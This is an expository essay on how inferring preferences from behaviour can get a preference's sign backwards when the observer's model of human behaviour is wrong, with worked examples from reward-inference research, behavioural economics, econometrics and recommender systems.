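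False beliefs about plain facts are less likely to reverse an inferred preference when there are many observations. In a 2017 essay on IRL with wrong human models, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours wrongly infers from this one trip that she wanted a walk rather than the café. But people who keep going to cafés usually find them open, so the error shrinks with more trips. The error persists when experience doesn't correct the belief. Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who takes a drug known not to work, perhaps because they believe it works, because pills were mixed up, or for its side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference, and another year of the same prescriptions wouldn't distinguish them.

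### Options the person never noticed

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) opens with a shopper who wants peanuts. The shelf holds an expensive pack in flashy wrapping and a cheap, dull pack with more peanuts, but she notices only the flashy one and buys it. An observer who assumes that she compared both packs infers that she likes flashy wrapping. The observer also infers that she likes paying more and getting fewer peanuts, which is the reverse of what she prefers.

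Over many trips, the outcome depends on how often she notices the dull pack. Suppose she would buy the dull pack 90% of the time if she saw both packs, which corresponds to a true difference of 2.20 in its favour.

| How often she notices the dull pack | How often she buys it | Fitted difference in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of trips | 90% | 2.20 |
| 80% of trips | 72% | 0.94 |
| 40% of trips | 36% | −0.58 |

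If she picks the better pack with probability p when she sees both, the inferred preference has the right sign only if she notices the better pack on more than 1/(2p) of her trips. That threshold is about 56% here, and 91% for a weak preference with p at 55%.

If she notices the dull pack on fewer than half of the trips, she will buy it on fewer than half of them however much she likes it, because she can't buy a pack she hasn't seen.

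Freedman and colleagues classify errors about a person's options by comparing the options the person had with those the observer assumed. Each class has a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person had the best option across both sets, judged by the person's true reward, and B if only the observer's set contained it. The number is 1 if the observer's set only leaves out real options, 2 if it only adds false ones, and 3 if it does both. Class B1 cannot occur, because a set that only leaves options out can't contain one the person lacked. Freedman and colleagues also exclude cases in which the person picks an option the observer had thought impossible, since the observer would then know the assumed set was wrong.

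Freedman and colleagues compared the classes in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A route started in one corner and could last up to 35 steps. The goal, in the opposite corner, was worth 2. Lava covered some squares to varying degrees, and both lava and time lowered a route's value. The choice set was a set of possible routes, and the simulated person always demonstrated the best one in it. The observer knew the value of the goal and inferred the weights on lava and time with the Boltzmann model. In each grid, they drew six random pairs of real and assumed choice sets per class, for a total of 24 runs per class.

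A robot then planned its own route using the average inferred weights. Regret was the true reward the robot would have collected if the observer had assumed the correct choice set, minus the true reward it collected when the observer assumed the wrong one. Negative regret means the wrong assumption helped.

| Class | Did the person have the best option? | Observer's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
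| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set usually made no difference to the robot's performance, but in rare cases it was disastrous. The worst run in B3 had a regret of 24.7, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2, and that run alone accounts for half of the class's total regret. The mean regrets for the A classes and B2 are small compared with the variation between runs.

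B3 can go so badly wrong because the observer judges a choice against the alternatives it assumes were available. If the demonstrated route has more lava than the average route in the assumed set, the observer treats that as evidence that the demonstrator likes lava. If the route is also longer than average, the observer treats that as evidence that the demonstrator likes long routes. The inferred preference is the exact opposite of the true one when the chosen route is the worst in the assumed set.

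In the A classes, the person chooses the best route in either set, so the chosen route can't be the worst unless it is the only one. In B2, the assumed set includes every route the person considered, including those she rejected as worse. Only in B3 can the observer leave out all the rejected routes and also add better ones that she never had.

In one example, a person has only two routes, both long and both through lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. Her true weights on lava and time are both negative. In a B2 version, the observer assumes she could also have taken shorter routes with just as much lava, and so correctly infers that she dislikes lava but wrongly infers that she likes taking her time. In a B3 version, her route is the longest of those the observer assumes she had and has the most lava, so the inferred weights are both positive.

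B2 therefore rules out a complete reversal only if the person considered at least two options, and even then a weight can be reversed. The peanut shopper's case belongs to B2 because the observer only added an option, but she considered just one option, and it is the worst in the assumed set.

Freedman and colleagues use their results to suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes A2 more common and B3 rarer. That advice would backfire for the shopper, because the original mistake was assuming that she had seen both packs. Assuming a large set of options is safer when people have noticed the best option, or at least have rejected something worse than what they chose.

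In a fifth grid, a single extra route in the observer's model led to a regret of 0.666. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since in ordinary speech a goal is where one stops. The observer assumed the person was also considering a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. When the person demonstrated a long route through some lava, as they had to, the observer inferred that they had rejected the lava-free one.

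#### When the errors cancel

The regrets for A1 and A2 are equal and opposite, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Take two choice sets, X and Y, from which the person would demonstrate the same route. Let R(X) be the true reward the robot collects after reading that route as a choice from X, and R(Y) the reward after reading it as a choice from Y. If X is the real set and the observer assumes Y, the regret is

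R(X) − R(Y)

If the person really chooses from set X and the observer assumes set Y, the regret is R(X) − R(Y). If Y is real and the observer assumes X, the regret is R(Y) − R(X), the same number with the opposite sign. When the two mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero, because one hurts as much as the other helps. A mistake can help because the wrong set can, by chance, make the observer more confident of the right reward.

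The proof requires that the person choose the same route from either set. That always holds in the A classes, where the best route is in both sets, but not in the B classes. The proof also requires that mistakes be equally likely in both directions, which is true of random draws but probably not of shops. A stock list records every pack on the shelf, not just the ones a shopper looked at, so an observer who relies on it will overcount her options much more often than undercount them.

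#### How economists infer attention

Economists can tell from choices alone whether somebody noticed an option. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option people haven't noticed doesn't change which other options they notice. Suppose a shopper buys the medium jar when the shelf holds a small, a medium and a large one, but buys the small jar after the shop removes the large one. Removing the large jar changed her choice, so she must have noticed it and still preferred the medium one.

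This method can't establish which pack of peanuts she prefers. If the shop removed the dull pack, she would still buy the flashy one, so there is no evidence that she ever noticed the dull pack.

A standard based only on choices gives a definite answer. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another if people never choose the second when the first is available, though their framework allows refinements. If she buys the flashy pack every time, it ranks first. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* also cites an example by Masatlioglu and colleagues in which the two approaches give different advice about a person's welfare. The attention method avoids the wrong sign here, but it often gives no ranking and only works if someone varies what is on the shelf.

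### Temptation and delay

Steinhardt and Evans use an example to show how an observer can mistake procrastination for indifference. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it is tedious, but she cares about having it done. She puts it off until the last day, then writes it.

Hyperbolic discounting is a common account of procrastination. In this model, a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + k·d, where a larger k means more impatience. Someone with k = 1 takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them today. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

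Suppose k is 1 for Alice, the work costs her 1 on the day she does it, and finishing brings a reward R the day after. Seen from this morning, the values are:

- work today: −1 + R/2
- work tomorrow: −1/2 + R/3

If R is 2.5, working today is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow about 0.33, so she decides to work tomorrow. The same calculation gives the same result every morning until the ninth day, when tomorrow would be too late. The choice is then between 0.25 and nothing, so she works.

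A rational person would do the task on the first day if R were greater than 1, and never if it were less. An observer who assumes that Alice is rational therefore takes each day of waiting as evidence that R is less than 1, meaning the paper isn't worth the trouble to her. That inference is wrong for every R between 1 and 3. If R is between 1 and 2, she keeps meaning to start but never does, even though on reflection the paper is worth the work to her. If R is between 2 and 3, she finishes on the last day, as in this example. If R is above 3, she starts at once.

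Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with an observer who assumed that Alice was rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, this observer was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A rough calculation shows why. Someone nearly rational who wanted the paper done would lose little by waiting one day, so she would have about a 50% chance of starting on any given day. Her chance of waiting six days in a row would be about 1 in 64, whereas the same wait would be unsurprising from someone who didn't care.

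When Alice finishes on the last day, the estimate of R rises back to roughly where it was before the first day. A rational person whose choices had little noise would not wait eight days and then work, whatever the value of R, so the observer can explain the whole sequence only by assuming that Alice's choices are very noisy. Such noisy choices contain almost no information about what she wants.

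So after the rebound, the observer no longer infers the reversed preference but doesn't know the real one either. The rebound also comes too late for software that has already acted on the reversed preference, such as a calendar assistant that cancelled the reminders on day six. People who never finish don't produce a rebound. A second observer in the simulation, who allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that Alice didn't care.

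#### The doughnut shop

Temptation can also reverse a preference between two things a person enjoys. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. In the paper's model, each place gives one reward on arrival and another a moment later, and the walker discounts hyperbolically.

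Suppose the doughnut gives 12 at once and −12 a step later, while the café gives 6 at once and 6 a step later. The doughnut's total is then 0 and the café's is 12. The table uses k = 1, with the doughnut shop two steps from the start and the café two steps further on.

| Where the walker is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12/3 − 12/4 = 1 | 6/5 + 6/6 = 2.2 |
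| At the doughnut shop | 12/1 − 12/2 = 6 | 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5 |

She sets out for the café but ends up eating the doughnut. An observer who considers only where she eats will infer that she prefers doughnuts. With the reward still split evenly, she would walk past the shop only if the café were worth more than about 20.6 in total. For any café worth between 0 and 20.6, the observer gets her preference backwards.

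Evans and colleagues call a walker like this naive, because she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. A sophisticated walker foresees it and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. The detour is informative because somebody who simply preferred doughnuts would have no reason to make it.

The test used three walks by the same simulated person. Two ended at the doughnut shop, and one took a detour to the café. An observer who ignored temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. An observer who allowed for temptation put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% said the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Both figures are close to 50%, so they are a better reason to doubt the preference for doughnuts than to be confident that the person preferred the café.

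People also disagree about what such a walk means. When Evans and colleagues asked participants to explain it without giving any background, they mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary tastes. The walker might not have known about a nearer doughnut shop, or might have liked this one better. In either case the walker did want a doughnut, so there is no reversal.

Experiments with children provide better evidence that a temptation can change a choice without changing the preference. In a series described by Bernheim and Rangel, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his collaborators offered children a small prize at any time or a larger one if they waited. Covering the small prize made the children significantly better at waiting, although it changed neither prize. Children over five preferred to have it covered and could explain why, much as the sophisticated walker prefers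 the detour. An observer who saw only the children with the uncovered prize would underestimate how much they wanted the larger one, and would wrongly conclude that some of them preferred the small prize to waiting for the larger one.

All of this assumes that the undiscounted total is what the person really wants. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) points out that the same choices fit more than one account. On one, the person values the future steadily, and a mistaken pull towards the present distorts the choice. On another, the person is truly very impatient, and the mistake is excessive anxiety about the distant future. The two accounts predict identical behaviour but differ on which choices are errors. Whether the doughnut example reverses the walker's inferred preference therefore depends on a normative assumption, in a way that the example of stepping in front of a car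 does not.

#### Ninety-nine dull days

An observer can also mistake patience for enjoyment. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks gives boredom a weight with the wrong sign, yet predicts 99% of the actions correctly.

An observer who understands the plan could predict all 100 days. But if this observer wrongly predicts two days off, accuracy falls to 98%, and a procedure that selects the more accurate model will choose the wrong one.

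Scoring the probabilities observers assign, instead of counting their correct predictions, makes it easier for the right explanation to win. Suppose the first observer gives boring work a 99% chance every day, and so gives the event on day 100 a 1% chance. The second observer earns a better total log score if they give what actually happens at least a 94.6% chance each day. An observer who understands the plan only vaguely will still fall below that threshold.

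The reversal depends on how much of the record distinguishes the two explanations, and a record that stops before day 100 may contain nothing that does. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet companies hold short records of many people, and that even their long records leave out most of life offline. A log may show a student reading course notes on most days but omit the exam and the internship it led to. Software that learned from such a log could keep giving the student boring work even after a shortcut to the goal became available.

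One objection is that the details of behaviour reveal the goal. For example, a student who reads only the chapters on the syllabus is probably not reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but cite a precedent from language modelling, where models that predicted each word from the previous few did better than models built on grammatical structure. The structure was real, but it mattered for too few predictions to make up for the errors in modelling it.

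### Memory

People often choose between experiences by how they remember them. The neuroscientists Berridge and Aldridge use Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's (1997) distinction between experienced utility, which is how good something feels while it lasts, and remembered utility, which is how good it seems afterwards. They also distinguish predicted utility, which is how good it is expected to be, and decision utility, which is the value shown in the choice itself. An observer who infers experienced utility from a choice assumes that all four agree.

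Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier used cold water to separate them in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). Each of 32 students went through two trials, one with each hand. In the short trial, the student held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed gradually to 15°C, which is still painful but less so for most people. The order of the trials varied between students. The students then chose which of the two to repeat as a third trial.

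Twenty-two of the 32 participants (69%) chose the long trial, which the Bradley-Terry model translates into a difference of 0.79 in its favour. The long trial was the short one plus another half a minute of pain, so an observer who assumes that people choose by the total of what they feel has to infer that the extra pain was welcome.

The usual explanation is that people remember an experience mostly by its worst moment and its end, and very little by how long it lasted. Suppose pain at 14°C is 8 on a scale of 10 and falls steadily to 5 during the extra half minute. Adding up the pain second by second gives 480 for the short trial and 675 for the long one. But if remembered pain is the average of the worst moment and the last, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 6.5, so the students avoided the trial they remembered as worse.

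On this account, extra pain reverses the inference only if it is milder than the pain just before it. Another 30 seconds at the same temperature would leave the remembered pain at 8, and the students would have no reason to prefer either trial. Colder water at the end would make the long trial worse in memory as well as in total, so the students would choose the short trial and an observer would correctly infer that they prefer less pain. The experiment fits this account, since about 80% of the students whose pain had eased towards the end chose the long trial, a higher share than in the whole group.

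The choice shows that a majority preferred the long trial as they remembered it, but not that they liked pain or would have chosen the same way with the two temperature records in front of them. The 69% figure is a rough estimate of how common the preference is, because with 32 students it is only about two standard errors above an even split.

It also doesn't settle which trial was better for them. They chose the worse one if we add up the pain of each moment. But a person lives with a memory for much longer than 90 seconds, and someone might decide on reflection that a milder memory is worth half a minute of mild pain. Even then, the inferred weight on pain would be wrong, because that person would be accepting the extra pain for the sake of the memory. Software that inferred from the choice that they liked cold water would add more time in the water at 14°C, which would increase the pain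 without improving the memory.

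## Where has revealed-preference economics found the wrong sign?

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938 so that economists could avoid guessing at what goes on in people's minds. They now use it to measure preferences, for instance by using wages to estimate how much workers dislike danger. Some of these estimates had a sign that economists did not believe, and they have spent decades finding out why.

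### Buyers who seemed to like high prices

CT scanners, which use X-rays to image the inside of the body, improved quickly after they went on sale in the 1970s. In *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations*, Trajtenberg (1989) tried to measure what the improvements were worth to buyers. He fitted a nested logit model, which is related to the Boltzmann model but treats similar options as closer substitutes. In some of his estimates the weight on price was positive, which, taken literally, means that hospitals preferred to pay more for the same scanner.

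The model of human behaviour assumed that the recorded features covered everything buyers cared about, apart from noise unrelated to price. But some scanners were better in ways the data didn't record, and those scanners cost more.

Suppose one scanner takes sharper pictures than another and costs $100,000 more, but the data record only the price difference. The sharper pictures raise a hospital's reward by 1.5, and paying the extra $100,000 lowers it by 1. With β = 1, the log-odds of buying the sharper scanner are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so 62% of hospitals buy it. An observer using these data infers that adding $100,000 to the price makes a scanner more attractive by 0.5. This is the same omitted-feature problem as with the flats and their photographs.

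Economists correct this with an instrument, a variable that moves the price without changing the product's quality. Suppose an exchange-rate change adds another $100,000 to the price of the sharper scanner, and its share falls from 62% to 38%. The log-odds then fall from 0.5 to −0.5. The pictures are as sharp as before, so the whole change of −1 comes from the price.

Instruments were designed for linear equations, whereas in a choice model the hidden quality sits inside a curved formula for market shares. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, got round this by running the formula backwards, from shares to average utilities. In the simplest case this gives

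ln(share of product) − ln(share who buy nothing) = value of recorded features − α·price + hidden quality

where α is how much buyers dislike paying. The left-hand side contains only data and the right-hand side is linear, so the usual instruments work.

*Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) applied the idea to nearly every car model sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990. The data had 2,217 observations, one for each model in each year it was on sale. The table compares the weights from an ordinary regression with those estimated using instruments.

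| Feature | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Price (per $1,000) | −0.089 | −0.216 |
| Horsepower relative to weight | −0.121 | 1.965 |
| Air conditioning as standard | −0.035 | 1.289 |
| Miles per dollar of petrol | 0.263 | 0.052 |
| Size | 2.341 | 2.355 |

The ordinary regression gave price a weight with the right sign but only about 40% of the size of the corrected estimate. It gave power and air conditioning negative weights, but both were within sampling error of zero, so a careful reader would have concluded that buyers didn't care about air conditioning rather than that they disliked it.

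Because well-equipped cars are expensive, understating the weight on price distorted the weights on other features and turned the one on air conditioning negative. The two sets of estimates imply that cars with standard air conditioning cost about $10,400 more than cars that matched them on the other recorded features, and that their log-odds of sale were 0.96 lower. At a price weight of −0.089, the extra cost explains 0.93 of that shortfall, leaving −0.03 as the weight on air conditioning. At −0.216, the extra cost alone would have lowered the log-odds by 2.25. They were only 0.96 lower, so air conditioning must have raised them by about 1.29.

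Berry and colleagues could tell that the ordinary regression estimates were wrong because they implied that carmakers were passing up profit. In this model, a 1% price rise cuts a car's sales by about α × price per cent, with the price in thousands of dollars. The ordinary regression put α at 0.089, so any car cheaper than about $11,200 would lose less than 1% of its sales. Its maker could have raised the price, built fewer cars and taken in more money, so a maker who wanted profit would already have done it. The regression implied this for 1,494 of the 2,217 observations. With instruments, the number fell to 22, and it fell to zero when the model also let tastes differ between buyers.

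Their instruments were the features of other cars. A car sells at a smaller markup when it has many close rivals, so the rivals' features affect its price without changing what the buyer gets. The method requires hidden quality to be unrelated to the recorded features, which is doubtful, since a maker who fits air conditioning probably fits better seats too. When economists later dropped this requirement and re-estimated demand from the same data, the average price elasticity doubled. The 1995 method had therefore corrected the signs but still understated how much buyers disliked paying.

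### Workers who seemed to pay for danger

According to the theory of equalizing differences, a dangerous or unpleasant job must pay more than the same worker could earn in a safe, pleasant one. That premium should then show how much workers dislike the danger. But in many studies the premium was negative, as if workers gave up pay to take risks. Brown (1980), in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market*, found that estimates with the wrong sign, or too imprecise to establish the sign, were fairly common.

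These studies compared workers with the same recorded characteristics, such as schooling and experience, and assumed that they could choose from the same jobs at the same wages. But some of these workers are more productive in ways visible to employers and missing from the data. They can earn more in any job, and they tend to use some of that advantage to get safer work.

Suppose every employer pays $2,000 extra for dangerous work. One worker could earn $50,000 in a safe job or $52,000 in a dangerous one. A less productive worker with the same record could earn $44,000 or $46,000. The first can afford to give up $2,000 and takes the safe job, while the second needs the money and takes the dangerous one. An observer sees a wage of $50,000 in the safe job and $46,000 in the dangerous one, and infers that workers will accept $4,000 less to do dangerous work. The inferred premium is the true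 premium of $2,000 minus the $6,000 difference in the two workers' productivity, or −$4,000.

Hwang, Reed and Hubbard (1992), in *Compensating Wage Differentials and Unobserved Productivity*, modelled workers who differed in their tastes and in both recorded and unrecorded productivity. They applied the standard method to this model and found that the bias could be surprisingly large.

Hidden productivity does not seem to be the whole explanation. Workers mostly take their productivity with them from job to job, so following the same people across jobs should correct the estimates. Brown had already tried this in 1980, and the estimates were hardly more plausible.

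Later models of job search suggest a reason. In these models, workers get occasional offers instead of choosing among all jobs at once, and they accept any offer that beats their current job. Suppose every worker would accept the danger for anything over $2,000 a year in extra pay. Dangerous jobs pay $44,000 or $48,000, and safe ones pay $48,000 or $52,000, perhaps because employers who can make work safe cheaply are also more profitable. Anyone in a dangerous job then accepts any safe job on offer, and nobody leaves a safe job for a dangerous one. If all four possible moves from a dangerous job to a safe one are equally common, workers who switch gain $4,000 a year on average and also escape the danger. An observer who follows them infers that they had been giving up $4,000 a year in wages to have the danger.

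As with the shopper's unseen pack of peanuts, the observer is wrong about the choice set. The observer assumes that a worker in a dangerous job at $44,000 turned down a safe one at $48,000, when nobody had offered it. In this case, the jobs workers leave are better evidence than their wages. At $48,000, workers leave the dangerous job for a safe one at the same pay but never move the other way. These moves correctly show that workers dislike danger, but an economist would need to know roughly how often each kind of offer arrives to estimate how much they dislike it.

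Economists had weaker grounds for rejecting the sign here than they had with cars. They relied mostly on the reasonable belief that people don't enjoy getting hurt, but no similar belief covers every feature of a job. People differ on whether they like working for a large employer, so if hidden productivity or a shortage of offers reversed the estimated weight on employer size, nobody would find the result odd enough to investigate.

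### Cautious people, or careless ones?

Economists often measure risk aversion with a list of gambles. Each row offers a safer option and a riskier one, and the riskier one becomes more attractive from row to row. The more often people choose the safer option, the more risk-averse they appear. Several studies found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse, but these studies implicitly assumed that everyone answered with about the same care.

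Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that random mistakes could produce this pattern. Mistakes bias the count of safe answers whenever most rows on the list have the same right answer. Suppose two groups have identical preferences, but one picks the wrong option in 5% of rows and the other in 30%. The table shows the average number of safe answers out of ten on two lists.

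| Rows in which the safer option is really better | Careful group | Careless group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 of 10 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Careless people look more cautious than they are on a list of choices where the riskier option is usually better, and bolder than they are on one where the safer option is usually better. If people with lower cognitive ability make more mistakes, an economist who uses only one list will find a relationship between ability and risk aversion whose sign depends on the list.

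Andersson and colleagues gave tasks with different built-in biases to a large group from the general Danish population, and found both a negative and a positive correlation between risk aversion and cognitive ability. The two results can hardly both be true of people's preferences. In the working-paper version (Andersson, Tyran and colleagues, 2013), they also fitted a model in which some people's answers could be noisier than others', and the relationship was no longer significant. This removes the evidence that had seemed to connect ability and risk aversion, though it doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

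This can happen without any individual's preference having the wrong sign, because the reversal is in the comparison between groups. It could still do harm, because a pension adviser who relied on the first list would steer less able clients towards safer investments than they wanted, and one who relied on the second would steer them towards riskier ones. A list with five right answers on each side would avoid the problem because the mistakes would cancel, but a list that is balanced for one person is unbalanced for someone with a different taste for risk.

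#### When more caution predicts more gambling

The usual formula can rank people's risk aversion in the wrong order even when they are equally careless. The standard random-utility model calculates the expected utility of each option and then adds noise, as the Boltzmann model does. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that greater risk aversion in this model can make a person more likely to take the riskier gamble.

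Suppose the choice is between $4 for certain and a coin toss for $10 or nothing. A common formula for the utility of x dollars is

u(x) = (1 − exp(−r·x)) / r

where r is the person's risk aversion. At r = 0, utility is simply the number of dollars. The table gives the sure sum that the person would consider exactly as good as the coin toss, and the chance of taking the toss in the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

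| Risk aversion r | Coin toss is worth | Difference in expected utility | Chance of taking the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 0.1 | $3.80 | −0.14 | 47% |
| 0.4 | $1.69 | −0.77 | 32% |
| 1 | $0.69 | −0.48 | 38% |
| 2 | $0.35 | −0.25 | 44% |
| 5 | $0.14 | −0.10 | 48% |

As r rises, the toss is worth less, but the chance of taking it falls only until r is about 0.4 and then climbs back towards 50%. For a very risk-averse person, the first dollar or so provides almost all the possible utility, and that total is small, about 1/r, so the two options have similar utilities. The noise stays the same size, so the model treats a strong preference for the $4 as near-indifference.

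An observer who sees someone take the toss 38% of the time can't tell whether their risk aversion, r, is 1 or about 0.17. Someone who takes it 44% of the time could have an r of 2, while someone who takes it 32% of the time has an r of 0.4, so an observer who assumes that the more risk-averse person takes the toss less often could rank them backwards. With this amount of noise, no r fits someone cautious enough to take the toss only 10% of the time. The closest fit is about 0.4, even if the person's real risk aversion is much higher.

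The fault is visible in the algebra before anyone collects data, so it is easier to find than the hidden quality of a scanner. Apesteguia and Ballester also showed that the problem disappears if the randomness is in r. A person is then a little more cautious on some days than on others, and takes the toss on days when r is below about 0.08, the level at which the toss is worth exactly $4 to them. Raising the person's typical r always makes such days rarer. The same fault affects estimates of patience, and Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza (2024) extended the fix to people who differ in both their patience and their attitude to risk.

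With this repair, if only r varies, nobody in the model ever takes an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, such as $3 instead of $4. Real people occasionally do, so an economist has to add some other kind of mistake to the model.

### Applicants who seemed to refuse money

Some graduate psychology programmes in Israel offer the same course of study with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two as separate places. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2020), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found that applicants often ranked the place without a scholarship above the same place with one. Taken at face value, these rankings suggest that some applicants wanted to avoid funding.

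A central clearinghouse has assigned these places since 2014, using deferred acceptance. Each applicant first applies to the place at the top of their list. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it can fit and rejects the others, who then apply to the next place on their lists. A programme can drop someone it has kept if a better applicant applies later. The process stops when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

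Under these rules, an applicant who ranks the funded place first and fails to get it has exactly the same chance at the unfunded place as someone who ranked the unfunded place first. Economists call this kind of procedure strategy-proof, meaning that no one can do better by misreporting their preferences. Analysts may therefore treat the submitted lists as a direct record of what people want, which assumes that applicants rank truthfully.

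The reversal is easier to establish here than in most markets, because the two options differ only in funding. Hassidim and colleagues also ruled out the obvious reasons to turn funding down. The organisers had told applicants in several ways that honest ranking was safe. Applicants knew that nobody would publish their lists, that funding counted as a sign of ability, and that it came with no conditions.

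Weaker applicants misreported more often, and a laboratory experiment found that being in a weaker position itself leads people to misreport more. One plausible explanation is that they don't expect to get the scholarship and would rather not ask for it, or think asking would hurt their chances of a place. The mistake does them little harm if they would have missed the scholarship anyway, so experience rarely corrects it. *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020), a market design blog post, reports that researchers have since observed similar misreporting in other markets.

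The size of this distortion depends on whose lists the estimate uses. If 20% of applicants put the unfunded place first, the Bradley-Terry model still gives funding a positive weight of 1.39. If an economist looked only at weak applicants and 60% of them put the unfunded place first, the weight would be −0.41. A university that trusted this estimate might cut scholarships for the applicants who were least confident of getting one.

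The same assumption causes errors in school choice, where they are harder to detect because there is no evidence as clear as a refused scholarship. Many estimates of families' school preferences treat their lists as truthful, but students often leave out a school they would love to attend because they expect to be rejected. Suppose 100 students all prefer a selective school to their local one, but 60 know their marks are too low and list only the local school. An observer who treats these lists as truthful would estimate a utility difference of −0.41 between the selective school and the local one, as if most students preferred the local one.

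In *Beyond Truth-Telling* (2019), which uses data from high-school admissions in Paris, Fack, Grenet and He instead assume that each student ends up at their favourite school among those whose cutoffs they met. In the example, only the 40 students with good enough marks could choose between the two schools, and all of them went to the selective one. The other 60 had no real choice, so where they went isn't evidence of which school they prefer. The estimate now has the right sign for the 40, but applying it to everyone requires also assuming that students with lower marks have similar tastes.

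These repairs require knowing the procedure and having a record of who could have got in. An economist who had only the finished lists could not detect the students who had given up on the selective school.

### Smokers who might want a tax

Economists broadly agree that cigarette taxes reduce smoking, but disagree about whether the taxes leave smokers better or worse off. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) pointed out that two models fit the evidence on smoking equally well but have opposite implications for smokers' welfare.

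In the rational addiction model, smokers take full account of the harm they will suffer later and smoke because the pleasure is worth it. A tax can then only hurt them, leaving aside what the government does with the money. If smokers are instead impatient in a way they later regret, a tax can help them carry out their own plans to smoke less.

Suppose a cigarette gives 5 units of pleasure now and causes 8 units of harm a day later, and the smoker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. The harm counts for only 4 at the moment of choice, so the smoker values the cigarette at 1 and lights it. A tax equivalent to 2 units lowers that value to −1, and the smoker stops.

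Two accounts fit the smoker's behaviour exactly. An observer who assumes rational addiction infers that the cigarette was worth between 0 and 2 to the smoker, and that the tax has taken this benefit away. But without discounting, the cigarette was worth 5 − 8 = −3, so stopping leaves the smoker 3 better off.

Even in the second model, a tax doesn't help everyone. A smoker who gets 7 units of pleasure from each cigarette still values it at 1 after the tax, keeps smoking, and is 2 worse off. The overall effect depends on how many people cut down and how many only pay more.

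The published version of 2005 explains that a fall in smoking can't show whether smokers gain from it, so the researchers used people's reports of their own happiness. They matched changes in cigarette taxes to surveys in the United States and Canada. Because a tax changes who smokes, comparing actual smokers before and after would have meant comparing different groups of people. Instead, they used people's other characteristics to estimate how likely each was to smoke, and compared likely smokers with everyone else. This comparison also removed the effect of anything else that made a whole state happier or unhappier when a tax rose.

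In both countries, higher taxes made likely smokers happier. The American survey covered 36,421 people between 1973 and 1998. According to the World Database of Happiness, a tax rise reduced the share of likely smokers who said they were not happy and increased the share who were "pretty happy", while the share who were "very happy" hardly changed. Gruber and Mullainathan conclude that the model with self-control problems describes smoking better, and that higher taxes therefore improve welfare. This fits with what smokers say they want, since eight in ten American smokers say they would like to quit, according to the NBER's summary of the paper.

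Comparing likely smokers with unlikely smokers wouldn't remove the effect of another change that coincided with a tax rise and mattered mainly to likely smokers, such as a change in benefits for people on low incomes. Likely smokers also include people the tax deterred from starting and people who would never have started anyway, so the group's average gain is weak evidence about any particular smoker. Using reported happiness to measure welfare is also a normative assumption. A smoker who feels calmer after giving up, but maintains on reflection that the cigarettes were worth it, would count as better off by the survey and worse off by the standard of reflective choice.

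## When do clicks and viewing time point away from what users want?

Social media companies learn what people want mainly from what they click on, watch and share. They use these records to run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or songs each person sees next. But a click doesn't show whether the user is better off for it, just as a cigarette sale doesn't show whether the smoker is.

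Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the usual method, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. For each item it could show, the system predicts how likely the person is to engage with it in various ways. It adds up the predictions and puts the items with the highest scores at the top:

score = w₁·P(click) + w₂·P(like) + w₃·P(share) + …

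Each w is a weight that the company chooses, and a real ranking often has hundreds more terms. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

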